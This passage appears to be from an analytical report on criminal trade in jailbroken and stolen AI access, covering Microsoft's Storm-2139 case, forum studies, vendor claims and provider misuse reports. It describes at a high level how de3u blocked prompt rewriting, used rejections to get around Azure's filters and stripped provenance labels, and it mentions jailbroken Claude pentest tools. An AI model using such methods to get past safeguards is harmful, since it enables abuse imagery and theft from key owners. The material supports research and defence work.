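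The most detailed source is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February 2025. It gives only Microsoft's side, and there is no sign that its claims have been tested at trial.

### What the group sold

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, its cloud computing service. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Its investigators found that the keys had been stolen from customers that included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

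Microsoft says in its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members of the group collected the keys from public sources. Developers sometimes publish code and forget that it contains a key. But in its complaint, Microsoft says it doesn't know how the group got every key, and mentions that at least one defendant had been active on a site for trading stolen data.

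Customers got two pieces of software. The first, de3u, was a simple program that let them use a stolen key to make images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing any code. That probably appealed to them, since Sophos found forum members asking each other for help with basic setup even where keys were on sale. The second was a relay server, which passed requests from de3u to Azure so that they seemed to come from the key's owner.

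Azure's safeguards still applied to requests made with a stolen key. The service checks requests and results for prohibited content, and by default it rewrites image requests to reduce certain risks, such as fake pictures of public figures. De3u tried to prevent the rewriting and showed users when Azure had rejected a request. According to Microsoft, these features helped the group work out how to get around the filters, so the group was selling a jailbreak tool as well as a login.

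The software could also remove the hidden label that Azure attaches to its images to show where they came from. Without the label, someone shown in a fake photo has a harder time proving that an AI made it. As with Kriminal, customers were hidden from the provider but not from the seller, whose relay server saved a copy of each image and logged the text of the requests.

### The alleged sellers

Microsoft originally sued ten people it could not yet name. It filed the complaint on 19 December 2024 under laws covering computer hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025), three of the ten had allegedly built the scheme and the other seven had used it.

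By February Microsoft had names for four people and some information about two other suppliers:

| Alleged supplier | Apparent location | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") | Iran | Controlled de3u's website and code, and stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the relay for Google's cloud, with what appear to be stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Had relay websites, stolen keys and a version of the relay for Azure and other companies' AI services |
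| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Controlled much the same things as Krysiak |
| Unnamed ("Sekrit") | Austria | Had links to a website in the relay network |
| Unnamed | Illinois | Had access to the relay software |

Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, though it can bring them again.

The blog post calls the four named defendants the primary developers of the tools, and Akin Gump's legal summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, describes them in roughly the same way. The individual allegations in the complaint are narrower, mostly about having access to or control over software, websites and keys, and don't establish who wrote what.

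In the blog post, Microsoft divides the group into creators who developed the tools, providers who modified and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. The first two roles probably overlapped. For example, Microsoft's chart shows Yadegarnia as a provider, but according to the complaint, Yadegarnia controlled de3u's code. Yuen, Krysiak and Tấn each had their own version of the relay, so removing one would not necessarily have stopped the others.

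Neither document gives a price, a number of sales or an estimate of what the sellers earned.

### What the users made

Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. It lists four users, known only by their online names, who it says produced misogynist images and nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

As far as Microsoft could tell, the other three users lived in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. They had also got into Azure unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. They may have just wanted a paid service for free. Microsoft chose whom to include, so the proportion of three out of seven can't be applied to all the customers, but these cases do show that some people may use a criminal service for ordinary purposes.

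Microsoft left the images out of its filings, along with the requests and the celebrities' names, so as not to spread the material or identify the victims. This is a good reason, but it means that outsiders can't check Microsoft's account of how many images there were or how severe they were.

Microsoft was in a good position to know what people had asked for, because Azure normally stores requests and results for up to 30 days, and authorised employees can review any that its systems flag. It was much less able to track what happened to the images afterwards. The complaint doesn't say how many people the images depicted or how widely anyone shared them.

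The damages Microsoft sought also give a rough idea of the scale. Under each of two copyright claims, it asked for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. For 2,500 acts, that range comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. The 2,500 figure is a minimum set by lawyers rather than a count, but it is consistent with the allegation of thousands of images.

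Most of the activity for which Microsoft gives dates took place between 26 July and 17 September 2024. Microsoft believes the group would have kept using the stolen keys if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. But it also says in the same complaint that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025, so cancelling the keys evidently did not stop the sellers.

### The seizure and the members' reactions

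A federal judge in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. The court filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

Microsoft monitored the group's discussion channels and published some of what it saw. Members speculated about which of them were the unnamed defendants and what might happen to them. One post said Fiz had revealed his name on two programming sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some people also posted the names, photographs and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

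Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame other people. On 11 January, the day after the filings became public, one accused Drago of using and selling Azure access. Another described a relay with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys and lying about donations, apparently meaning that they passed off stolen keys as donated ones. If so, some users may not have known their access was stolen.

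With 3,500 users, this relay would be larger than Kriminal, which claimed 2,300. But the number comes from an email by someone trying to get other people into trouble, and nobody has confirmed it.

Microsoft says the reaction shows that legal action can be a powerful deterrent. The messages are good evidence that members were frightened, at least for a few days, but not that anyone stopped. Some of the people who wrote to the lawyers may have been competitors who stood to gain if a rival closed.

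### Where the case stands in 2026

In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. It has announced little since.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of its operations up to June 2026, lists the group under another name, FizzDogg. According to the timeline, the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence, though it includes such results for some other cases. For instance, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing business to two to three years in prison in February 2026, 15 months after Microsoft moved against their websites. Microsoft would probably have mentioned arrests in the Storm-2139 case if there had been any it could discuss.

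Law360 lists no news stories about the case after January 2025. The lawsuit may have ended without news coverage, because a court can rule against defendants who never respond. Such a judgment would be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

### Who pays for stolen access

Kriminal's operators apparently paid for their customers' messages, but when a seller uses stolen keys, the keys' owners pay. The seller still has the costs of finding keys and running a relay, but these barely rise with the number of messages, so almost any price is profitable.

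Research by the security company Bitsight found one reseller offering a version of Z.ai's GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 95% below the official price of $1.12 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). A reseller who bought access at the official price would lose about $1.07 on every million tokens.

Bitsight doesn't say where this reseller's access came from. GLM is an open-weight model, so a reseller could run it on rented hardware, though doing that for a twentieth of the official price would be difficult. The reseller could also be using stolen keys or free credits, or giving customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

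The owner of a stolen key can lose a lot of money. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions three recent cases of AI theft, in which one organisation lost nearly $1 million, a software architect was billed $25,000, and an organisation that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits. Okta sells login security and has an interest in alarming examples, so these losses are unlikely to be typical.

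The testing organisation may have been METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. MSSP Alert reports that METR accidentally exposed a key in March 2026 and that intruders used it for three weeks. METR generates so much model traffic that it had trouble telling the intruders' use from its researchers'. The key ran on free credits and had no spending limit. A smaller customer might have noticed sooner, which makes a large customer's key more useful to a thief.

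Stolen access also changes who suffers when a provider enforces its rules. If Microsoft confirms abuse of an Azure account, it normally emails the customer, who can explain or fix the problem. It may suspend the customer's access if the abuse continues. When the key was stolen, that customer is the victim of the theft. The person who made the images loses only the use of one key, and the seller can switch to another.

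This protection lasts only as long as the supply of keys. Thieves can get keys in bulk. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a single collection of stolen data that contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, the codes that keep someone logged in to a website. But an owner can cancel a key within minutes of noticing a strange bill, so a seller with regular customers has to keep finding new keys. Some sellers of AI access don't do this and just keep the buyer's money.

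### A hacking tool that runs on other people's keys

By 2026 criminals were using stolen keys for more than chat and images. The main product in Bitsight's research is MONST3R-AI, which a seller advertised on a restricted forum as an automated tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems. The buyer supplies stolen keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which the software uses to scan a list of targets. The seller doesn't host a model, and the keys' rightful owners pay for the scans.

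Pogorelec writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a model behaves the same way whoever owns the key. The software must therefore also include a jailbreak or make requests that the models accept as legitimate security testing.

The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, or about five per machine. Bitsight could not verify this but argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. But a "finding" can be anything from a flaw that lets an attacker in to outdated software that no attacker could exploit, and free scanning programs have produced long lists of both for years. To know what the AI added, someone would have to run MONST3R-AI and a free scanner on the same machines and compare the serious flaws each found.

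Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys specifically for tools like this. That is plausible because an automated scan can use far more computing than a person typing questions, which makes free access more valuable. The scans would also produce larger bills, which the keys' owners might notice sooner.

The same research covered thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Jailbreaking was the most discussed AI topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%, while skilled members became more interested in open-weight models. These trends are consistent with buyers losing interest in packaged chatbots and looking for direct access to good models. However, mentions of ransomware on the same forums fell by 49%, probably in part because of police action and moves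 to closed channels, so the drop in chatbot mentions may not mean that the chatbots lost customers.

Customers of the packaged chatbots can be exposed by the sellers as well as by the model providers. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users. Many sellers use that name, and it isn't clear which of them lost the data or how many of the users had paid.

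### From a free tutorial to a product in three months

Cheap keys also make it easier to become a seller. On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim published a free tutorial on jailbreaking Claude on a Russian-language forum. On 21 June he returned to the forum with a product that used jailbroken Claude models to find weaknesses in websites. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trim claimed he built the product around a Claude API key he bought from a Telegram reseller for $4.

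The $4 is Trim's own figure, and it isn't clear how much use of Claude that bought. Mascellino calls the key "grey-market", which could mean it was stolen or resold against Anthropic's rules. Either way, the cost of access was not much of an obstacle. The process mainly required Trim's time and took 82 days in all.

Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and also named partners who would help make money from the product. Maor's (2026) report for Cato Networks, *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, describes it as fully productised and commercially marketed. But an advertisement and free trials don't show that anyone bought it. There are no published figures for customers, income or successful attacks.

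Cato regards Trim as an early example of a broader trend. One seller is weak evidence for a trend, but the case fits Lin and colleagues' 2023 finding that criminal services were already packaging jailbreaks that resembled free ones. Trim is a particularly clear example because the same person supplied both the free tutorial and the paid product. Forum members had the tutorial for almost three months before the product appeared, so those with enough skill could already have used it. The product would mainly help people who couldn't, or didn't want to, do the work themselves.

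### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The four Storm-2139 users who made sexual images of celebrities could have used free open-weight image models in 2024 instead, if they had a reasonably powerful computer and some patience. Without de3u and the stolen keys, someone with an old laptop and a passing interest might have given up and never made the images.

Microsoft's evidence doesn't show which kind of user these four were. It would help to know whether they had made similar images before they found the service, and what they did after it lost its website. Microsoft could see when they stopped using its own service, but not whether they switched to another company's, and at least three of the alleged suppliers had relays that worked with other companies' models.

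The emails to Microsoft's lawyers also suggest that other sellers of Azure access were operating at the time. If so, a customer could have switched to one of them by changing little more than the address. A fall in abuse on Azure after the seizure would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive, and Microsoft hasn't published figures on that abuse either.

The financial harm is easier to attribute. If the same users had pasted free jailbreaks into their own accounts, or run a free model at home, the companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey would not have paid for their use. De3u made the stolen keys more valuable by letting beginners use them, though the thieves might otherwise have sold them to someone else.

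## What cybercrime forums say about the tools, 2022 to 2026

People who want jailbreak tools, and some who have bought them, discuss them on cybercrime forums. The broadest study of these discussions is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They found plenty of curiosity about criminal chatbots, but hardly anyone who described getting anything useful from one. Security companies that watch similar forums report a booming market. Both findings could be right, because the companies mostly count posts and advertisements.

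### How the researchers chose what to read

The researchers used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. This produced 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895.

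Many of these threads, which Hughes and colleagues call AI-relevant, probably had little to do with AI. "Model" and "prompt" are ordinary words, and seven eighths of the original matches were older than ChatGPT. When software grouped the remaining threads into 122 topics, the researchers judged only 11 to be about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month.

The grouping also missed relevant threads. In a check of six AI boards on one forum, the software left 43.7% of threads without a topic. It needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it could easily miss a new product discussed in only a few threads. The topic counts are therefore a better guide to trends than to the total amount of AI discussion.

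For a second round of sorting, the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on their own computers for four days. They were particularly interested in "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code. The model gave each thread one of five labels:

| Label | Threads |
|---|---|
| The person uses vibe coding | 1,821 |
| General discussion of vibe coding | 432 |
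| AI has changed how the person works | 244 |
| AI has helped the person overcome a barrier | 106 |
| Other | 95,292 |

About 80% of the 2,603 threads that the model did not label "other" were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The "barrier" label was meant to identify people who had used AI to do something they couldn't do before, which is one of the main worries about jailbreak tools. If the researchers had trusted that label, they could have reported 106 such cases, but they ignored the labels and read the threads themselves.

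They read 3,203 threads: the model's 2,603 picks, 300 random threads from across the forums and years, and 300 from across the topics. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were essential because the model's picks, though longer and more detailed, were mostly about vibe coding, which the researchers had told it to look for. Other uses of AI were far more common on the forums, and some never appeared among the model's picks.

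### Requests for free access, and few successes

Forum members were sceptical of the paid tools from the beginning. In late 2023 Sophos studied the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS and the English-language Breach Forums and Hackforums. Two of the four had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. One member warned others against paying for basic jailbreaks. Another tried a demo of XXXGPT and found it still refused to write malware.

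XSS had an official chatbot, which its administrator built on GPT-3.5. The chatbot refused to help members write malware, and one member tried to jailbreak it and failed, although good free jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 were circulating that year. Sophos found that criminals weren't very interested in AI, a result it called "counter to our expectations". Sophos sells protection against cybercrime, so it had little to gain from this finding.

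Hughes and colleagues found much the same attitude in a far larger collection. Many people asked for free access to WormGPT and similar tools, but few discussed what they had done with them. Some speculated about the future of AI-driven crime, and others excitedly posted chats in which a tool discussed something illegal, usually in very general terms. People who wanted working code said they had to supply a lot of expertise themselves.

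The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these tools to learn to hack or to build working software. They also cite a smaller study by Benoît Dupont, Chad Whelan and Serge-Olivier Paquette, which examined 160 threads and found very little successful use of custom criminal models.

The requests for free access are weak evidence of demand for a paid product, because someone who wants to play with a criminal chatbot for an evening may not want to pay $100 a month for it. Hughes and colleagues think much of the interest is social. Newcomers enjoy trying out and talking about criminal chatbots together, much as they enjoy installing a hackers' operating system or buying cheap criminal services. They also want to learn from other members, and a chatbot can't replace that.

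Beginners can also use attack scripts that somebody else has already written and tested, instead of asking a chatbot to write them. The forums are full of these scripts, which members sell, or give away once they become less effective. An estimate of how much harmful use a jailbreak tool adds should therefore account for these scripts as well as free jailbreaks.

Discussion of AI models made for criminals has declined since early 2024, although developers kept advertising new ones until late that year. WormGPT, the most famous, always came up in fewer than 25 threads at a time. Forum members talked more about jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, which WormGPT's seller had recommended when he closed the service.

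But by late 2024 those jailbreaks were hard to find and often lasted a week or less. Many members said DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American models. Some shared jailbreaks for open-weight models running on their own computers, where no provider could update the safeguards. Those models were slower and generally much less capable.

### Coding assistants in 2026

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026. The main change came in January, when large numbers of forum members began using Claude to write software, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly wanted help with ordinary programming for illegal businesses rather than with malware. The benefits still went mainly to people who could already program.

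Jailbreaks remained a popular subject but became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that AI companies were blocking the simpler ones. More forum members advertised AI skills or offered services such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. Of the 575 threads the researchers read, 548 were among the language model's picks, and they had warned that its picks from the earlier years would be "wholly misleading" if used alone. The researchers used the model to find threads about vibe coding, so the selection may account for some of the increase in vibe coding they found. A separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

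The keyword search returned 175,290 threads this time, 77,395 more than before. If all the additional threads were posted after the first search, the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. The paper doesn't discuss this increase. AI discussion may have quadrupled, or the archive may have gained new forums and older posts since the first search.

### Fake resale of accounts

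Forum members have traded chatbot accounts for years. When Sophos found stolen ChatGPT accounts on sale in 2023, its researchers weren't sure what the buyers would do with them. The threads that Hughes and colleagues read suggest that some people wanted cheap premium accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits. Others wanted to regain access after a ban.

By 2026 scammers were exploiting this demand. Hughes and colleagues saw many more fake offers, usually of access to Claude or an upgrade to its Max plan, and forum members had noticed them too. The researchers don't say how many people lost money.

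The scam works because it imitates a real trade. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026), a summary of research by the security company Trellix, describes an automated bot on Exploit that buys stolen Claude login sessions and sets the price by the account's subscription plan and remaining usage. A fake reseller only has to post an advertisement. The victims are unlikely to go to the police, because they were trying to buy something stolen.

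In a count of advertisements, these fake offers look the same as genuine ones.

### Do imperfect safeguards still help?

Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards are useful even if people can get around them. When a jailbreak stops working after a few days, its users have to find another and test it. This may not bother someone with a single question, but it is a serious problem for a criminal business that relies on thousands of answers a day. They compare this to police action against sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. New sites replace the closed ones, but the disruption still makes the business more expensive to run. The paper is generally critical of the AI industry, so Hughes and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour this conclusion.

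Comments that the security company ReliaQuest collected support the idea that safeguards make misuse harder. One forum user complained that the censorship of GPT models "gets stronger and stronger with each update". But ReliaQuest also found threads ranking uncensored models, and concluded that many criminals choose the least restrictive model that is good enough and cheap. If one provider strengthens its safeguards, people may simply switch to another model. The safeguards still reduce harm if that model is worse or if some people give up.

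The researchers say that safeguards hold back beginners, but they also say that a lack of technical skill was never the main obstacle to cybercrime, because ready-made scripts are so common. If skill matters so little, removing the safeguards might not lead to much more hacking, so the lack of successful beginners is weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

The argument is more convincing for sexual images. In 2023 a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of women for $1 each, so at least some sellers thought customers would rather pay than make the pictures themselves. In early 2026 people used Grok's image generator, which had very few restrictions on sexual content, to make sexual and violent images of real people. The abuse prompted calls to ban X, the social network that includes Grok. Weak safeguards were probably not the only cause of the abuse, since Grok being built into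 X also made the images easy to share.

### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of services like the $1 pictures could help measure how well safeguards work. If a model becomes harder to jailbreak, a seller has to do more work and will probably charge more. Researchers can record advertised prices without observing any crimes.

It would be difficult to apply this to chatbots, because the tools whose prices are known are different products. The original WormGPT cost €100 a month in 2023, and WormGPT 4 cost $50 in 2025. Antipov reports that another service, MessiahGPT, gave customers 50 free requests in 2026 and then charged from $8 a month, but Trellix couldn't confirm what it runs on. Taken at face value, these prices suggest that safeguards have become much weaker, which contradicts the forum members who say that jailbreaks have become harder to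 find.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Computing gets cheaper, and free uncensored models limit what sellers can charge. A seller with stolen API keys can undercut the provider.

Scams can push prices down too. A buyer who would pay $40 for a month of working access, but expects half of all sellers to deliver nothing, would value the offer at only $20. If sellers cut their prices in response, a wave of scams would look like a weakening of safeguards.

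A better measure would be how much more customers pay for a jailbroken version of a model than the provider charges for the original. If a seller charges $30 for messages that would cost $10 from the provider, the extra $20 covers the jailbreak, the customer's anonymity and the seller's profit. If the extra cost rose to $40 just after the provider improved its safeguards, the improvement would be the most likely reason. Researchers would have to buy the service regularly to check that it still worked, and they would need to know how many customers it had, because a higher price does little to reduce misuse if everyone pays it.

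Image prices are easier to compare because customers buy single pictures rather than unknown amounts of access to an unknown model. But the paper gives only one price list, from the second quarter of 2023, so it can't show a trend.

### What open forums leave out

CrimeBB mainly covers forums that anyone can join, so the study has little evidence on invitation-only groups or large criminal organisations. Some communities may also have moved to Discord or Telegram. People who find a profitable method have a reason to keep it secret, because others could copy it. Hughes and colleagues accept this but argue that successful methods usually lead to guides, tutorials and services for sale, and they found few of these. Their argument is reasonable for methods that are worth selling, but some methods are worth more if they are kept secret.

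Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes a case that a forum study would probably have missed. Researchers first thought a team had spent several months building VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware. Files that its developer accidentally exposed showed that one person had made it with the paid version of an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Without those files, outsiders might never have learned how much of the work AI had done. VoidLink is better evidence of what a skilled programmer can do with a mainstream tool than of what jailbreak sellers offer. AI companies can use their own records to find some of the users who don't discuss their work on forums.

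A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then became less common. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the methods had started to work well and people no longer needed to discuss them. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined too, but the researchers interpret that as disappointment, because members had shared strategies and reported successes with the articles but not with the chatbots. This distinction depends on their reading of the threads, since the numbers alone are consistent with either explanation.

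Forum posts don't show how many crimes people commit with these tools. One gang that uses a jailbroken model effectively and never posts about it may matter more than a thousand threads by frustrated beginners.

### Where AI comes up in fraud discussions

In *All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues studied a single forum, Dread, which is one of the largest English-language forums on the Tor network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 expressions related to AI. These appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total.

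| Stage of fraud | Subjects of the communities | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the stage's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

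About 97% of the mentions came from the communities on hacking, stolen cards and fraud methods, although the paper's text gives 86%. AI first came up in the community about banks in May 2024 and in the one about money laundering in February 2025. ChatGPT had 375 matches across the nine communities, compared with 109 for WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar products combined.

AI was rarely mentioned in the last two stages, partly because the communities were small. But even allowing for their size, they mentioned AI only about a third as often as the other communities outside hacking. At the average rate for those other communities, the one on banks would have had about nine mentions and the one on money laundering about 16. They had three and five.

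The stages are also a rough guide to what people were doing. Someone who used a chatbot to write messages to victims would probably mention it in the general fraud community, where it would count as "technique" even though the messages are part of carrying out the fraud. The search terms apparently didn't include "AI" by itself, so the search would have missed a comment like "I got AI to write it". Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is of limited use in the later stages, is taking time to spread there, or is used but not discussed in semi-public forums.

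The study also measured interest by counting comments. In the stolen-card communities, posts about AI received a median of eight comments after ChatGPT's release, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI came up most often, such posts got no more attention than others. The researchers suggest that people comment on AI posts partly because they are unusual. If so, a lively discussion of a new criminal chatbot may be weak evidence that anyone will use it.

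### Reports of surging supply and demand

The trade appears to be growing much faster in security companies' reports. Halcyon's figures, which Cynthia Kaiser presented at a conference in June 2026, come from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, according to Muncaster. RED Security, a Russian company, counted advertisements on underground forums (CNews, *RED Security*, 2026) and reported separately on packaged services (CNews, *Red Security*, 2026). *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024*, Kishon's 2025 article for the security company KELA, gives an earlier estimate.

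| Company | What it measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| KELA | Interest in jailbreaking | Up 50% in 2024 |
| Halcyon | Posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools | From 38 in December to 1,486 in February |
| RED Security | Advertisements for AI tools for attacks and fraud | About fivefold in the year to October 2026 |
| RED Security | Advertisements for packaged AI services | Threefold in a year |

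Halcyon's survey of Telegram channels usefully adds to the academic studies, and the increase it found may be real, but it also covered deepfakes and AI-powered call centres. RED Security's figures are similarly broad. Deepfakes made up 25% of the AI advertisements and jailbreak prompts 22%. The company analysed more than 700,000 advertisements, but CNews doesn't say how many concerned AI.

RED Security's two growth figures don't fit well with its claim that the trade has moved from separate prompts towards packaged services. Packaged services now make up 34% of posts about AI attacks and fraud. But if all AI advertisements increased fivefold and those for packaged services only threefold, that share would have fallen from about 57% a year earlier. The company may have used different categories for the two counts.

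REGIONS.ru's *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (2026) describes the fivefold increase in advertisements as an increase in demand, but the number of advertisements doesn't show how many customers the sellers have. The article also quotes Grigory Pozdeev of RED Security, who said that the attacks are often primitive and fairly easy to detect. He was more worried about the number of attempts.

Trellix bases its warning on the products it found. It concludes that criminals now need less skill because they can buy abilities they lack. But it couldn't confirm all of the seller's claims about APEX AI, an attack-planning tool that cost $100 a month in one version. Someone on Exploit posted a program for attacking a known software flaw and said that APEX AI had helped create it. This is one of the few reports of success, but the person may have been connected to the seller.

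### How advertisements can outgrow use

A seller can multiply advertisements without a new product or customer by posting them on the backup channels that Kaiser described. If ten sellers with one advertisement each start posting it on five channels, the number of advertisements rises from 10 to 50, the same fivefold increase as RED Security's.

Safeguards can also increase the number of posts, because people have to keep looking for replacements when jailbreaks stop working. In 2023 the smaller families of free jailbreaks lasted an average of 42 days, so always having a working one would have taken about nine a year. If each lasted only five days, it would take 73. The 50% increase in interest that KELA reported is therefore compatible with the frustration that Hughes and colleagues found on the forums in late 2024.

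AI has also made it easier to create products and advertisements. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen many people announce software they built with AI and then complain that they can't make money from it. Other members use chatbots to write long posts meant to improve their reputation. If AI brings in more sellers but not more buyers, there will be more advertisements and the average seller will earn less.

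A leak from one "hacker AI" service suggests that few users pay for such tools. Researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the service's source code and found that about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users, or about 5%, had bought access (Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026)). If the same share applied to Kriminal, about 115 of its 2,300 claimed users would be paying customers.

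The seller had advertised tools for scanning networks and producing malware that changes its own code, but the 200 customers didn't get them because they didn't exist. The service used an ordinary open-weight Mistral model to summarise public articles about cybersecurity, with a system prompt telling it to act like an AI without limits. One service can't represent the whole market, but the leak is better evidence of use than advertisements are.

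The companies that report these surges also sell protection. After presenting Halcyon's figures, Kaiser recommended AI-based systems that detect suspicious behaviour, and Trellix's advice also focuses on monitoring unusual activity. Their counts may still be accurate, and some vendors make more restrained claims. Rapid7 says that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work and haven't taken up autonomous hacking as expected.

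Security companies have little commercial reason to look for duplicate advertisements or find out how many customers a seller has. They generally don't release the posts behind their figures, so outsiders can't remove the duplicates and recount. Academic researchers can, however, apply for access to CrimeBB and check Hughes and colleagues' work.

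## Misuse cases reported by AI companies

Several AI companies publish misuse cases they have investigated. They can check what people do with a model, at least on their own systems, whereas forum posts show what people say about jailbreak tools. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, the companies seldom mention a bought jailbreak. Criminals more often bought or stole access to a model and gave it their own instructions.

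### Eight cases from 2025 and 2026

Five of the cases in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The case of the ransomware seller comes from an earlier Anthropic report (2025), the case of the Cambodian scammers from TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and the case of the makers of sexual images from Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139.

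| Who acted | Reported by | What harm followed | How they got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese app studio | Anthropic | AI personas posed as real people to at least 25,000 users of dating apps | Bought from resellers; the studio wrote its own instructions |
| Scammers in Poipet, Cambodia | OpenAI, through TechRadar | Romance, investment and fake-police scams | ChatGPT accounts; jailbreaks not stated |
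| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Anthropic | Theft of data, including millions of payment card records, and ransom demands | Partly API keys stolen from victims |
| A French-speaking political hacker | Anthropic | Theft and publication of political and personal data | API keys the hacker found exposed online |
| Russian-speaking spies | Anthropic | Theft of emails and drone technology, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | Not stated |
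| An Iranian malware developer | Anthropic | Spyware and fake login pages aimed at Iranians; no known victims | Free accounts; the developer's own wording |
| A ransomware seller | Anthropic | Ransomware for other criminals to use | Not stated |
| Storm-2139's alleged customers | Microsoft | Sexual images of celebrities | Stolen access sold with software for getting past filters |

Storm-2139 is the only one of the eight cases in which a bought product clearly helped people get past a model's safeguards. The app studio bought access to Claude, but it didn't need anyone else's jailbreak. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the political hacker stole keys for themselves.

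In cases marked "Not stated", the person may still have bought a jailbreak. The company may not know where the prompts came from, or may leave that out to avoid advertising a method that works.

In other cases, a provider documents a tool but not any harm from its use. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed that Xanthorox ran partly on Gemini but didn't connect the service to any particular victim.

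The romance and investment scammers in the Cambodian case were using ChatGPT, although FraudGPT was advertised to customers like them. OpenAI had already reported a probable Cambodian "task scam" in June 2025, and that October its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described an organised scam network, apparently also in Cambodia, that was trying to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to mistakes. The scammers may also have had criminal chatbots that OpenAI couldn't see, but they evidently still found ChatGPT useful.

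Some harmful projects may not require a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises Google's findings on several state-backed groups. An Iranian group used AI models, including Gemini, to find email addresses, research targets from public sources and translate text for deceptive messages. Salespeople and journalists use models for the same kind of work every day. Other groups asked for help with malware, which a model is much more likely to refuse.

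### What the dating-app studio bought

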